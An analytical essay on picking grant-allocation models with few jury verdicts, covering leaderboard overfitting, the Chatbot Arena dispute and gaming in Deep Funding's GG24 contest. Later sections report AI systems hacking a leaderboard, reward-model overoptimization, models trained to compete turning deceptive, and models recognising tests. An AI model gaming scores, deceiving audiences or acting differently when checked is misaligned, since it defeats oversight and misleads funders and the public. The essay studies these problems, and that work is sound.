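The Ladder doesn't limit the number of entries, and with *k* entries and *n* verdicts its error is at most of order (log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3). It guarantees only that the best score so far is accurate, so builders don't learn how their other entries did. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log *k* / *n*). For 30 entries, a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, their theorem requires about 250,000 verdicts with repeated feedback, compared with 1,418 for fixed entries. The larger number is a worst-case figure,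 and the Ladder held up well against the attack with 4,000 verdicts.

Blum and Hardt also offer a version of the Ladder that automatically sets the margin at one standard error of the difference in score between the new entry and the old. Suppose the foundation uses it on a public leaderboard of 20 verdicts. A builder changes four of the model's answers, three from wrong to right and one from right to wrong, which raises the score from 60% to 70%. The standard error is exactly 10 points, so the gain doesn't exceed the margin and the builder still sees 60%. On a leaderboard this small, the Ladder hides most real progress as well as noise.

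A builder with several accounts can get round the restriction by comparing the accounts' scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of verdicts needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest applying the rule to each place on the leaderboard instead of to each team, so that nobody needs to know who owns which account.

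With 20 verdicts, the foundation would probably do better to publish no scores during the contest. It could tell each builder once whether their model beats the baseline, which would help them catch a broken file but give them too little information to tune the model.

### Why Kaggle contests have mostly escaped

Overfitting to leaderboards has been much less common than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 entries. It compared entries' public leaderboard scores with their scores on the private data that decided the final ranking. If builders had overfitted badly, the public scores would have kept rising while the private ones stalled.

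The study found little sign of overfitting. In the four largest contests scored by the share of correct answers, public and private scores rose together, even though one contest received more than 35,000 entries. Among the top 10% of entries, where overfitting should be worst, the two scores typically differed by about one percentage point or less.

Blum and Hardt had offered the possible explanation that builders who use a leaderboard only to check whether a new model is well ahead of their last one are in effect following the Ladder's rule. When Blum and Hardt tried the Ladder on one real Kaggle contest with 1,785 entries, the rankings barely changed because there had been little overfitting to prevent.

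Roelofs and colleagues examined the 34 contests scored by correct answers more closely and found five with unusually large differences between public and private scores. One had not divided its data randomly. Another had about 4,000 test cases, all from brain recordings of only seven people. The other three had very small test sets, with 90 public cases in one contest and 100 and 209 private cases in the others. They treated all five contests as outliers and suggested 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum.

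The outliers are the relevant cases for a grant contest, because the foundation's 50 verdicts are fewer than the items in any of those test sets, and Deep Funding's trial had about 700 comparisons. The contest with seven people is also a warning. A juror brings the same tastes to every comparison, so the organiser learns less from 20 comparisons by one juror than from 20 by different people.

The Kaggle study also does not show that the winners were the best models. It compared scores and deliberately left out changes in rank, because chance alone can reorder entries whose scores are close. Blum and Hardt tested the top ten entries on one contest's public leaderboard using 8,400 private cases. After allowing for the number of comparisons, they could distinguish the first entry only from the eighth and ninth.

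Errors in the jury's verdicts make it even harder to tell good models apart. Suppose a much larger panel would reverse 20% of the verdicts, and that these errors are independent of the models' errors. A model that agrees with the larger panel at rate *a* then has an expected score of 0.2 + 0.6*a* against the jury. A model that agrees 70% of the time will score 62% on average, and one that agrees 60% of the time will score 56%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, so the foundation needs about 2.8 times as many verdicts to detect it. If the larger panel would reverse 30% of the verdicts, the foundation needs more than six times as many.

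On Kaggle, labels are often plentiful and fairly clear, so building a better model is usually the easiest way to raise a score. But with only 20 disputed verdicts to score against, it may be easier to match one juror's odd decision, which counts as much toward the score as matching a sound one.

### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

A builder can also gain from testing many versions in private and publishing only the best. This practice led to a public dispute over Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which anyone can enter a question, see answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the head-to-head votes between them.

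*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests. It found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that the site let companies withhold the scores of unreleased versions. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested how much selective release could help by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, though the paper's summary box still gives about 100 points for ten versions.

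LMArena's organisers disagreed in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said the 100-point figure depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary, and the true advantage was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. They also noted that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, and that any company could test as many versions as the site had capacity for.

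A rough calculation suggests that 11 points is about right for identical versions. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard deviation of a score is about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 equal versions would gain about 14 points by chance. The two identical copies had wider margins of error, about 20 points either way. If Meta's 27 versions had been equally good and had margins that wide, the highest-scoring one would have looked about 20 points better than it was. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions is plausible only if the versions differ in quality or have very few votes.

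If the versions do differ in quality, the two sides disagree about whether choosing the best one is a problem. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that makes the organisers' case, argues that picking a better version is different from picking a lucky one, and that a benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is fair if everyone has the same chance to test versions and choose the best, and if companies release the version they tested. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories, and no guarantee that the model on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

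"The Leaderboard Illusion" warns that companies could train their models to please LMArena's voters. It estimates that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models had together received 29.7%. In the paper's experiment, training a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that the test used 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so it didn't show what would happen with human voters. The experiment does show that training on data from a leaderboard's users can greatly improve a model's results on similar questions without making it much better at anything else.

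LMArena's best defence is that it keeps collecting votes, so a lucky version loses its advantage over time. The site also promised to mark some scores as provisional until a released model had 2,000 fresh votes. The foundation has only 50 verdicts. If a builder enters ten versions under different names and one does well by luck, no further verdicts will correct its score before the money is paid out. The foundation should therefore limit each builder to one final entry, publish every score, and use exactly the model it tested.

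Even when many people vote, the top model can depend on a few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing as little as 0.003% of the votes (three in every 100,000) could change the top model on popular sites of this kind. The researchers looked for the most influential votes to remove, so losing a few at random would rarely change the result. But when the leading models are that close, a few dishonest votes might change which one wins.

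The dispute didn't reduce demand for the rankings. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the site, now called Arena, had reached $100 million in annualised revenue from paid evaluations.

### Getting more out of 50 verdicts

The foundation can't collect 1,418 verdicts, but it can choose more carefully which applications its jury reads. Suppose it uses old grant decisions to narrow the field to models A and B, and the two agree on 900 of the 1,000 new applications. The jury's verdicts on those 900 can't show which model is better, because on each one both models will be right or both wrong. A random sample of 50 would include only about five of the 100 applications on which they differ.

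If the jury would side with A on 60 of the 100 disputed applications, A is better by 2 points overall. A random sample of 50 applications would put A first only about two-thirds of the time. If the foundation instead draws all 50 from the disputed applications, A should come first more than 90% of the time.

This design doesn't measure how good either model is, since the jury never reads an application on which they agree, and both could be rejecting the same good projects. To compare the winner with the baseline, the foundation could include the baseline as a third competitor and draw some of the applications from those on which the baseline disagrees with A or B. It should fix the number of applications in advance and draw them at random after the builders have submitted their final files. Otherwise a builder could change a model's answers on the disputed applications, or someone at the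 foundation could pick applications that favour one model.

If the two models' results are still close, the foundation can choose the cheaper or simpler model. It could also average their forecasts, so it doesn't have to decide which model was lucky.

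## Whether competitors learn to judge well or to pass the check

A model can match the jury's verdicts because it weighs applications much as the jurors do, or because its builder worked out what the check rewards. The two kinds of model look the same on a leaderboard and differ only on the 950 applications that no juror reads. Deep Funding is a good place to look for the difference because builders have to explain their methods to win a prize. For GG24, the organisers also set aside $10,000 for the best explanations, and many of the builders were frank. According to the opening post of *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, builders could post their explanations after the contest closed, so nobody could copy a method in time to use it.

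### Statistical fits and simulated jurors in the 2025 trial

One team in the 2025 trial reported finishing sixth by fitting its entry to the public leaderboard. Another entry, a graph neural network (a model that learns from the links between projects), was in the provisional top ten but scored nothing on held-out comparisons, which were not in the data it had been given. An operator explained in a reply under *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* that 407 of the trial's 628 published comparisons had been used for training or the public leaderboard. That left about 220 for the final ranking.

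Simple methods seem to have done better. A plain statistical fit finds the weights that best match the jurors' comparisons and uses no other information about the projects. duemelin used this method in the trial, relying only on the contest's own data and scoring formula. Ash, another entrant, concluded in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that cautious fits held up better than elaborate models of individual jurors. But a plain fit is of limited use to a foundation because it can't give a weight to an application that no juror has compared with anything.

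Another entrant in the thread where duemelin posted came closer to what a foundation needs. The entrant gave nine language models, including GPT-5 and Claude, tools for searching the web and GitHub, had them compare projects two at a time, and turned their 612 comparisons into weights with the formula used for the jurors. The entry led the public leaderboard most of the time without training on the jury's data. This is the best evidence from Deep Funding that models can predict a jury by judging the projects themselves. But the 45 projects were well known, so the models may have picked up other people's opinions of them. They would have less information about a first-time applicant.

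### One score for every project

GG24's contest had separate leaderboards for project weights, originality scores and dependency weights. Omniacs.DAO, the runner-up in GG23, let ChatGPT and Grok choose its next entries based on the scores of its previous ones. "It wanted to leaderboard hack a bit, and we didn't stop it," the team wrote in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*.

On the originality board, the team led for a while by giving every project 0.76, without judging any of them. The board's scores had revealed that the jury's average was 0.7688. If that entry had decided the grants, every project would have kept 76% of its money and passed 24% to its dependencies. Out of $10,000, Remix, a browser-based tool for writing Ethereum programs, would have passed on $2,400 instead of the $500 implied by the jury's score of 0.95. SP1, a system for proving that a program ran correctly, would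 also have passed on $2,400, instead of the $4,750 implied by its jury score of 0.525.

The organisers eventually published the jury's originality scores for 16 projects. Guessing 0.76 for every one of them gives an average error of about 0.12. The entrant bobsloki, writing in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, used language models to assess each project's originality and scored 0.18, worse than that baseline. A second entry that followed the pattern of past leaderboard scores got 0.03, although bobsloki had predicted that it would do worse than the first.

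The 0.03 covers very little, however. The average of the 16 published scores is exactly the 0.7688 that the board had revealed, so the board was almost certainly testing only those 16 projects. duemelin tried to infer the jury's verdicts on all 98 projects from 25 past entries and their scores. The inferred verdicts had almost no correlation with either the organisers' baseline or a language model's ratings. That may be because the other 82 projects had no effect on anyone's score, so the scores contained no information about them.

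### Nothing for half the projects

On the leaderboard for project weights, Omniacs.DAO made its largest late improvement by assigning zero weight to about 29 of the 98 projects, which cut its error from 0.3626 to 0.3275. The team thought jurors disliked spreading money over minor projects. That may be true, but the scoring rule also favors low guesses for projects with a small chance of impressing the jury, because it doesn't square the gaps between guesses and the jury's weights.

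On 3 June 2026, the organisers published the jury's weights for 50 of the 98 projects. The entrant Achankun had spent three months reducing an error from 0.43 to 0.26. Copying the published weights reduced it to about 0.00000000005, which won first place. Achankun concluded in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that "the best model is the jury itself".

That is true only for projects the jury has already judged. Achankun's entry gave each of the other 48 a share of about 0.00000000005. If it had divided GG24's $350,000, those 48 projects would have received less than a tenth of a cent between them. One of them is Vyper, a programming language for Ethereum contracts. Before the contest closed, the organisers released 171 individual comparisons, which covered nine of the 48. Ash fitted weights to these comparisons and got much larger weights than expected for Vyper and two others of the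 nine. The entrant wizofoz09 thought the weights for Vyper and one of the other two were implausibly large, since they rested on few comparisons, but nobody argued that Vyper deserved nothing.

Ash's final entries gave 19% to 24.5% of the $350,000 total, or between $66,000 and $86,000, to the 39 projects that still had no jury data. Suppose the jury's full verdicts gave Achankun's 48 projects 20% of the money. The copied entry would then send $70,000 to the wrong projects. Its error would be 0.40, because the score counts both the money missing from the 48 and the excess given to the 50. That would be nearly as bad as the 0.43 Achankun started with.

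No one could have seen any of this from the public board. wizofoz09 also copied the published weights but kept an estimated share for the other 48 projects, and scored about 0.0000000001. The board therefore seems to have scored only the relative weights of the 50 projects. An entry that funded the other 48 and one that gave them nothing both got practically perfect scores. The gap between first and third place was less than two-thousandths of a cent on a $350,000 pool.

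### Three projects out of 83

The dependency board covered even less. Entrants had to submit 3,677 weights, dividing credit among the dependencies of 83 projects, but the public score depended on only three of those projects and 162 of the weights. Most entrants didn't know this until May 2026, when the organisers published the jury's weights for all three projects. Anyone could then copy the 162 weights and score 0.0000. One entrant explained in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that the organisers wanted to level the field, because some people had been testing the board heavily and a few had used several accounts.

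An entrant called James had led for several days with a score of 0.164 before the original deadline. The organisers then extended the deadline and published the evaluation data, which was hard on people who had done well without the answers. The entrant who described the reasons had made 19 submissions in six days, improved by a total of 0.013, and later realised that this was fine-tuning to three projects.

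Some entrants learned about the jury from the published weights. For example, bobs noticed that the jury gave no credit to TypeScript, which Hardhat, a tool for Ethereum developers, relies on. TypeScript comes from Microsoft, which doesn't need a grant. A model could apply the same reasoning to the other 80 projects. Ash counted how many of Hardhat's files used each dependency and found that a testing library called Chai appeared in 161 of them. Language models had rated Chai as unimportant, but the jury gave it 6% of the credit.

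Other improvements would not carry over. Ash reached 0.0753 with instructions telling a language model that three dependencies of Prysm, a program for running Ethereum, should each get about 0.20. The jury had given each exactly 0.20. Ash said the model reached its figures independently, by following the reasoning in the instructions. But Ash also rated one model below another for answering 0.154. Choosing the model that best repeats the answer in its instructions doesn't identify the one with the best judgment.

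### How the models did on projects they had not seen

The organisers held back other verdicts for the final ranking. They had not announced that ranking when entrants wrote their accounts, and they do not seem to have published it since. Several entrants ran a similar test themselves by training a model on two of the three published projects and measuring its error on the third. The table shows their results on the leaderboard's scale, where 0 is perfect and 2 means that all the credit went to the wrong dependencies.

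| Method | Average error on the three published projects | Average error on a project left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| AI-suggested starting weights | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| bobs's decision trees | 0.12 | 1.34 |
| bobs's neural network | 0.14 | 1.23 |
| bobs's simple model with hand-set rules | 1.15 | 1.60 |
| A three-minute decision-tree baseline | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Ash's model with 22 features | 0.36 | 0.38 |

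An error of 1.34 means that about two thirds of a project's credit went to the wrong place. The trees that looked nearly perfect on the published projects were only slightly better than an equal split on a new one, and much worse than the AI-suggested weights the organisers had supplied. bobs described these results as "not pretty" and doubted that three such different projects could stand in for one another.

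The three-minute baseline did better because it started from the AI-suggested weights and learned only how to correct them. Measured on the same scale, its error on new projects was about 36 times its public score. Its author thought the two agreed, but was comparing a public score of 0.0175, which is a total for a project, with an average error of 0.0151, which is for a single dependency. Ash's model had the best result on left-out projects, but that result probably overstates its accuracy, since Ash had adjusted the model after studying its mistakes on all three.

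*Lessons from Building Verdict* describes an AI model that suggested weights to help jurors vote, and one entrant reasoned that most jurors would change only a few of them. If so, an entrant could score well by predicting the suggested weights. This would have worked poorly on the three published projects, where copying the suggestions gave an error of 0.84. A funder should still avoid giving jurors suggestions that entrants can also see.

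Entrants' own tests were more encouraging on originality. Umair reconstructed which of the 98 projects depended on which others and lowered the scores of those that relied heavily on the rest. When Umair left out each of the 16 published projects in turn, the average error was 0.061. Momin's model had an error of 0.086 when it hadn't seen the answers, though it matched all 16 perfectly when it had. Giving every project the same score would have produced an error of 0.12, so both models had probably learned something about originality. Sixteen projects are too few to show which model was better, and because none of them scored below 0.525, they don't show how either would do on the least original projects.

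### What the leading entries could have cost

Achankun's lead didn't misdirect any grant money. GG24's money normally follows market prices, according to Gitcoin's *About This Round*. A trader who believed the copied entry would have to sell tokens in the other 48 projects and would lose money if the jury valued them above the selling price, whereas the public leaderboard had no financial penalty for the same mistake.

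The contest still affected the market somewhat, because the operators planned to use it to find good builders and give them credits for trading. Someone who reached the top by copying 50 weights could therefore get credits without showing that they could price the other 48 projects. The contest mattered more in the trial, where the winning entry divided the money and later screened candidates for GG24.

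A contest can prevent copying by choosing its test cases after entries close. In the first round of the K Prize, a contest for AI systems that write software, 616 teams submitted entries before the organisers began to collect the test set (Konwinski, 2025, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*). Entrants could not have tuned their systems to those cases, however many times they submitted.

Deep Funding's format makes this harder, because builders submit a file of weights for a fixed list of projects. The operators want future builders to submit working bots instead, so that the bots can be reused in later rounds. Organisers could also run the bots on projects chosen after the deadline. The foundation could do the same by asking for the model itself and giving it applications that arrived after the builders had finished.

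### When it pays to be careful

Even with secret checks, a builder has to decide how much effort to spend on each case. Suppose model A can read every document attached to an application, which costs £2 more than reading the summary. Call this extra cost *c*. The jury checks each application with probability *p*, and *L* is the average amount a builder loses by having been careless on a case that the jury checks. Care pays if

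*p* × *L* > *c*

The foundation checks 50 of its 1,000 applications, so *p* is 0.05 and *L* has to be more than £40.

The fine for a wrong decision has to be larger than *L*, because a careful model can disagree with the jury and a careless one can be right by luck. If careful decisions fail the check 20% of the time and careless ones 40%, carelessness raises the chance of a fine by only 20 percentage points, so each fine has to be more than £200 for *L* to exceed £40. A careful builder would still expect about ten fines, costing £2,000, on top of £2,000 for the extra reading. The foundation would therefore have to pay at least £4,000 more than the builder's other costs, or only careless or overconfident builders would take part.

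A contest gives builders a different incentive because it offers a prize and no fines. If the prize is £5,000 and careful reading raises A's chance of winning from 30% to 50%, that care is worth £1,000 to the builder but costs £2,000. The foundation would need to double the prize for the builder to break even.

These calculations depend on nobody being able to guess which cases the jury will read. If the foundation sets a fine of £300, *L* is £60. With a random draw, carelessness then costs an average of £3 per application, so builders earn more by being careful. But builders might discover that the jury concentrates on 200 applications for large grants and takes only five of its 50 cases from the rest.

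| Applications | Number | Number checked | Chance of a check | Average cost of carelessness | Cost of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, with a random draw | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | £3.00 | £2.00 |
| Large grants, with a predictable draw | 200 | 45 | 22.5% | £13.50 | £2.00 |
| The rest, with a predictable draw | 800 | 5 | 0.625% | £0.38 | £2.00 |

A builder who wants to make money will be careful with the 200 and careless with the other 800. On average, the jury will agree with 78% of the decisions it checks, close to the 80% it would find if the model were careful throughout. If it checked all 1,000 applications, it would agree with 64%. The foundation would have to raise the fine from £300 to more than £1,600 to make care worthwhile on the 800.

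Deep Funding's checks are partly predictable in this way because, under the proposal for its market, judges assess selected projects with volatile prices or signs of manipulation. Checking suspicious cases makes sense, but a trader who moves a price slowly could expect to avoid attention. The foundation could split its checks, using 25 on applications drawn at random from all 1,000 and the other 25 where it suspects a problem. Every application would then have at least a 2.5% chance of a check, and a fine of £400 would be enough to make careful reading break even.

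On GG24's dependency board, the 162 scored weights made up 4.4% of the total, close to the foundation's 5%. But all of them came from three projects, and once entrants knew this, there was no chance that the public score would include a check on the other 80. No fine can make careful work worthwhile if the work will never be checked. Only the verdicts held back for the final ranking gave entrants a reason to keep working on those 80 projects.

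The model may also recognise a check even if its builder can't, since models can often tell when someone is testing them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted. The foundation should therefore take its checks from real decisions the model has already made, in the same format as all the other decisions.

### Why agreement between models is a poor substitute

With only 50 verdicts, the foundation might be tempted to reward models for agreeing with one another on the applications the jury hasn't read. Economists call this peer prediction. It is meant to make honest reporting worthwhile even when no one knows the right answer, and it relies on the idea that a careful evaluator should expect other careful evaluators to notice the same things.

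In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016), Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown compared peer prediction with spot-checks. They considered evaluators, such as students marking one another's work, who can either put effort into examining each item or glance at something simple, such as its title. If everyone bases their report on the title, they all agree and collect the reward without doing the work. They showed that peer prediction can't rule this out when evaluators can coordinate on easily observed signals.

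Suppose the foundation pays a model £3 each time it agrees with another model. Two models that read carefully and judge independently might agree 75% of the time. Each would earn an average of £2.25 per application and keep 25p after paying £2 for the reading. Two models that looked only at the applicant's university might agree 99% of the time and earn an average of £2.97 each.

The simpler scheme checks a random sample of an evaluator's reports against a trusted evaluator's and pays a fixed amount for the rest. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown found that it gave stronger guarantees of honest effort, with fewer trusted checks, than a large set of peer-prediction schemes that also used such checks. Their result requires the trusted evaluators to be unbiased, although they can make random mistakes.

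GG24 suggests that AI models would agree with one another especially easily, whether or not they were right. bobs found that past entries typically had a correlation of about 0.99 on the dependency weights that the public board didn't score. Another entrant assembled 17 candidate entries, built with several AI coding tools and under different method names. Seven of them correlated with one another at between 0.85 and 1, and the entrant judged that the 17 amounted to about three distinct models. The entries had learned from similar data, so their agreement was no evidence that they were right.

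### What competing for a score teaches a model

So far the builders have done most of the gaming, by choosing which entry to submit. Training a model to win can also change how it behaves. The classic measurement of this is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They needed a standard they could consult as often as they liked, so they used a large AI model in place of human judges. They trained smaller models to imitate its judgments, then optimised a language model to get high scores from those smaller models.

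At first, both the imitation's score and the large model's score rose. With more optimisation, the imitation's score kept rising while the large model's score levelled off and then fell. When the researchers drew many answers and kept the one the imitation liked best, the large model's score roughly followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far the choice has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write, and α and β depend on the imitation. The score peaks at *d* = α/2β. At twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared, and beyond it the answers are worse than the ones the model gave before anyone optimised it.

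For an answer picked from *n* attempts, *d*² is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The distance *d* therefore grows slowly with the number of attempts, from about 1.56 for the best of 30 to about 2.43 for the best of 1,000. Imitations that were larger or had learned from more verdicts also allowed more optimisation before the score fell. Imitations trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

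Deep Funding's trial had about 700 comparisons, but predicting weights for a short list of projects is easier than judging free-form text. The experiment is also old, and its language model was far weaker than current ones. It is still relevant because it separates the score from the quality the score is meant to measure. Similarly, entries on GG24's public boards approached zero error while their errors on new projects stayed large.

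In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained two small open models to compete for an audience's approval, using feedback from simulated customers, voters and social media users. The training made the models more successful but less honest, even when they were instructed to stay truthful.

| Setting | Gain from competing | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
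| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The increases in bad behaviour are relative to each model's starting rate. If 2% of a model's posts had contained disinformation, a rise of 188.6% would bring that share to just under 6%. The audiences were language models playing people, and real customers or voters might be easier or harder to fool.

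In a grant contest, the risk depends on what the jurors see. A builder who submits only probabilities can't use them to sway the jurors. If the models also write a case for each applicant, or help the jurors as Buterin has suggested, jurors may reward the most persuasive model, and builders will train their models to persuade. The foundation can reduce this risk by having jurors record their verdicts before reading anything a competing model wrote.

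Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Aaron Roth and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025). They studied a person who takes advice from several AI models, none of which shares that person's goals. They proved that the person can do nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned model if some weighted average of the models' goals comes close to the person's own and the models' providers compete strategically.

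Suppose the foundation wants to fund projects by merit. Model A's maker has customers in the north and values northern projects at 3 points above their merit, while B's maker values them at 3 points below. The two goals average to merit alone, so the condition holds. A's maker has a reason to point out the strengths of northern projects and B's maker their weaknesses, and the foundation can learn from both.

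Now suppose both makers sell cloud computing and favour projects that would need a lot of it, A by 3 points and B by 1. Every weighted average of their goals is still biased towards those projects by at least 1 point. Adding a third maker with the same interest wouldn't help, however hard they competed. The condition is easier to meet when models are more varied, but the near-identical entries in GG24 suggest that having many entrants doesn't guarantee variety.

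One of the theorems covers a person who tries several models for a while and then picks the best one, which is close to the foundation's plan. But it assumes that the person can tell which model served their own goals best. The foundation has only 50 verdicts to go on, and if the jury shares the makers' preference for projects that need a lot of computing, those verdicts won't reveal the bias. The foundation could instead check, for each interest the makers share, whether at least one entry comes from someone without it. If none does, it could pay a university or a charity to enter a model of its own.

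## Whether the jury is a sound standard

Whichever method the foundation uses, it will adopt the model that agrees best with its jurors. If the jurors contradict one another, the winner may be the model that happened to suit the people who took part. Deep Funding offers the best evidence on whether jurors agree, because its organisers have collected verdicts on the same kind of question since late 2024.

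### How often two jurors agree

Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors made 611 pairwise comparisons for Deep Funding's pilot. Thirty jurors compared Ethereum's core projects, which are fairly similar in importance, and the other 21 compared the much more varied software those projects depend on. Few pairs went to more than one juror. The table covers the pairs that exactly two jurors saw.

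| What the jurors compared | Pairs | Both chose the same project | 95% range | Implied chance that one juror gives the majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core projects | 60 | 63% | 51% to 75% | 75% |
| Dependencies | 28 | 89% | 73% to 96% | 94% |

Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the result for core projects is barely better than chance. The true range is probably wider because the same jurors appear in many of the pairs.

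The last column assumes that each juror independently has a chance *a* of giving the answer that most of a much larger jury would give. Two jurors agree when both give that answer or neither does, so their rate of agreement is *a*² + (1 − *a*)². For core projects, *a* is about 0.75, so a model that always gave the majority answer would match a single juror only about 75% of the time. With a juror error rate of about 25%, the foundation would also need nearly four times as many verdicts to tell two models apart as it would with an error-free jury.

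To choose a model, the foundation should get one reading of most cases and repeat a few to find out how noisy its jury is. Asking several jurors about each case would make the verdicts more reliable, and a majority of three such jurors would be right about 85% of the time. But if the jury has time for only 50 readings, three readings each would cover only about 17 applications, and the smaller sample would hurt the choice of model more than the better verdicts would help it.

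The 89% for dependencies is less impressive than it looks. Allan Niemerg, who built the voting app for GG24, writes in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that this part of the original exercise largely failed. The lists mixed essential libraries with formatting tools and other trivia, so many comparisons were absurd. Jurors therefore agreed most on the comparisons for which a funder has the least need of a jury. Applications close to a funding cut-off are usually similar, so the 63% is a better guide to how a grant jury would perform.

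The pilot's organisers also disagreed about how long jurors should think, suggesting anything from five seconds to ten minutes per pair. The median time was 2.8 minutes for core projects and 1.3 minutes for dependencies. Jurors who took longer over core projects did not give systematically different verdicts. On dependencies, the slower juror usually gave a smaller multiplier but rarely chose a different project.

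This gives organisers some reason to ask for more verdicts and less deliberation. But the times run from one vote to the next, so they include typing and interruptions, and jurors may have spent longest on the hardest pairs. There were also no correct answers to check the verdicts against. An organiser could learn more by assigning time limits at random and seeing whether agreement changed.

### How much one verdict can move

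Jurors found it harder to say how much better one project was than to say which was better. Gasquez, whose nine language models led the trial's public leaderboard for most of the contest, examined 407 of the jurors' comparisons and found that no juror ranked A above B, B above C and then C above A. But some jurors gave inconsistent multipliers. For example, a juror might value A at three times B and B at twice C, but A at only twice C instead of six times.

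Across about 650 comparisons, Niemerg found a median multiplier of 5, while the weights that best fitted all the answers implied a median ratio of only 1.8. Niemerg concluded that jurors exaggerated differences roughly threefold. That may be partly right, but disagreement alone could explain most of the gap. Niemerg also found that jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which project should rank higher. That is what one would expect if 72% of jurors favoured A and 28% favoured B. If all of them gave a multiplier of 5, averaging the logarithms would produce a ratio of

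5^(0.72 − 0.28) ≈ 2

The consensus would be close to 2 even if every juror believed in a fivefold difference. If organisers then urged jurors to give smaller numbers, the grants would become even more equal, but the jurors would still disagree.

One juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix. After the organisers reconciled that answer with the others, Solidity's share came to about 25% of all the money. The app didn't show jurors the effect of their answers, so the juror may not have intended to give Solidity so much.

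An extreme verdict has so much influence because there are few others to dilute it. In Gasquez's data, 78.5% of the matchups had been seen by only one juror. When he removed the most influential juror, who had made 17 comparisons, projects' weights changed by an average of 34%. Removing the next most influential, who had made 23, changed them by about 5%.

The result also depends on the formula used to combine the jurors' verdicts. In the pilot, a calculation using the Huber loss gave 30% of the credit to the repository of Ethereum Improvement Proposals, the documents that describe changes to the network. Gasquez reports that jurors did not find weights that large reasonable. A squared-error fit by duemelin to 374 of the trial's comparisons gave the same repository about 17%. The two calculations may not have used identical data, so the formula might not explain the whole difference. On a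 pool of $350,000, that difference would be worth about $46,000 to the repository. An organiser should choose the formula before seeing which projects it favours.

### Who turned up, and whose verdicts count

Niemerg built the Verdict app in late 2025 to fix some of these problems. Jurors picked the three projects they considered most valuable out of 98. The app then added seven at random, and jurors could swap any of those seven for another random project. The app showed a short AI-written summary of each project and let jurors skip comparisons they didn't feel qualified to make. Some jurors still worried that they didn't know all 98 projects well enough to choose three.

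Verdict was open to almost anyone, and Buterin shared the announcement. After about three months, around 50 people had logged in and roughly 20 had finished. Niemerg concluded that the main obstacle was motivation. Most of the verdicts came from people whom Devansh Mehta, one of the round's operators, had contacted personally. Almost all the verdicts on dependencies came from sessions in which Mehta met with a project's maintainer in person or by call. Niemerg considers the data from those sessions the best in the round, but they are also the sessions in which an operator could most easily influence an answer without meaning to.

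The operators' status report, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, counts about 200 comparisons between core projects, which is consistent with 20 jurors making ten each. Since every comparison involves two projects, the average project appeared in only about four of them.

The committee that accepts only well-reasoned verdicts consists of Mehta, Andrew Coathup and Conor Svenson, and two votes are enough to add a member. Coathup and Svenson come from the Dev Tools Guild, which had projects in the trial, and nearly all the trial's projects went on to GG24. Mehta helps run that round, whose recipients include Deep Funding's own repository. All three members therefore have ties to projects that could gain from their decisions, though this doesn't show that the committee has favoured anyone. The operators call the arrangement a stopgap.

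With so few verdicts, rejecting one can change a project's grant substantially. Suppose a typical project has won two comparisons and lost two, each by a factor of 5, against projects of average weight. The four verdicts cancel out, and the project gets an average grant of about $3,600. If the committee rejects one of the losses because its explanation is thin, averaging the logarithms of the other three verdicts values the project at about 1.7 times its rivals, and its grant rises to roughly $6,000. A committee member who sincerely finds arguments stronger when they support a familiar project could raise its grant this way without noticing.

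The operators plan to track what share of verdicts the committee accepts, but that figure wouldn't show who gained from its decisions. They could publish every rejected verdict with the reason for rejecting it, and calculate the weights with and without the rejected verdicts. Committee members could also step aside when a verdict concerns their own group's projects, and finish their reviews before looking at the market's prices.

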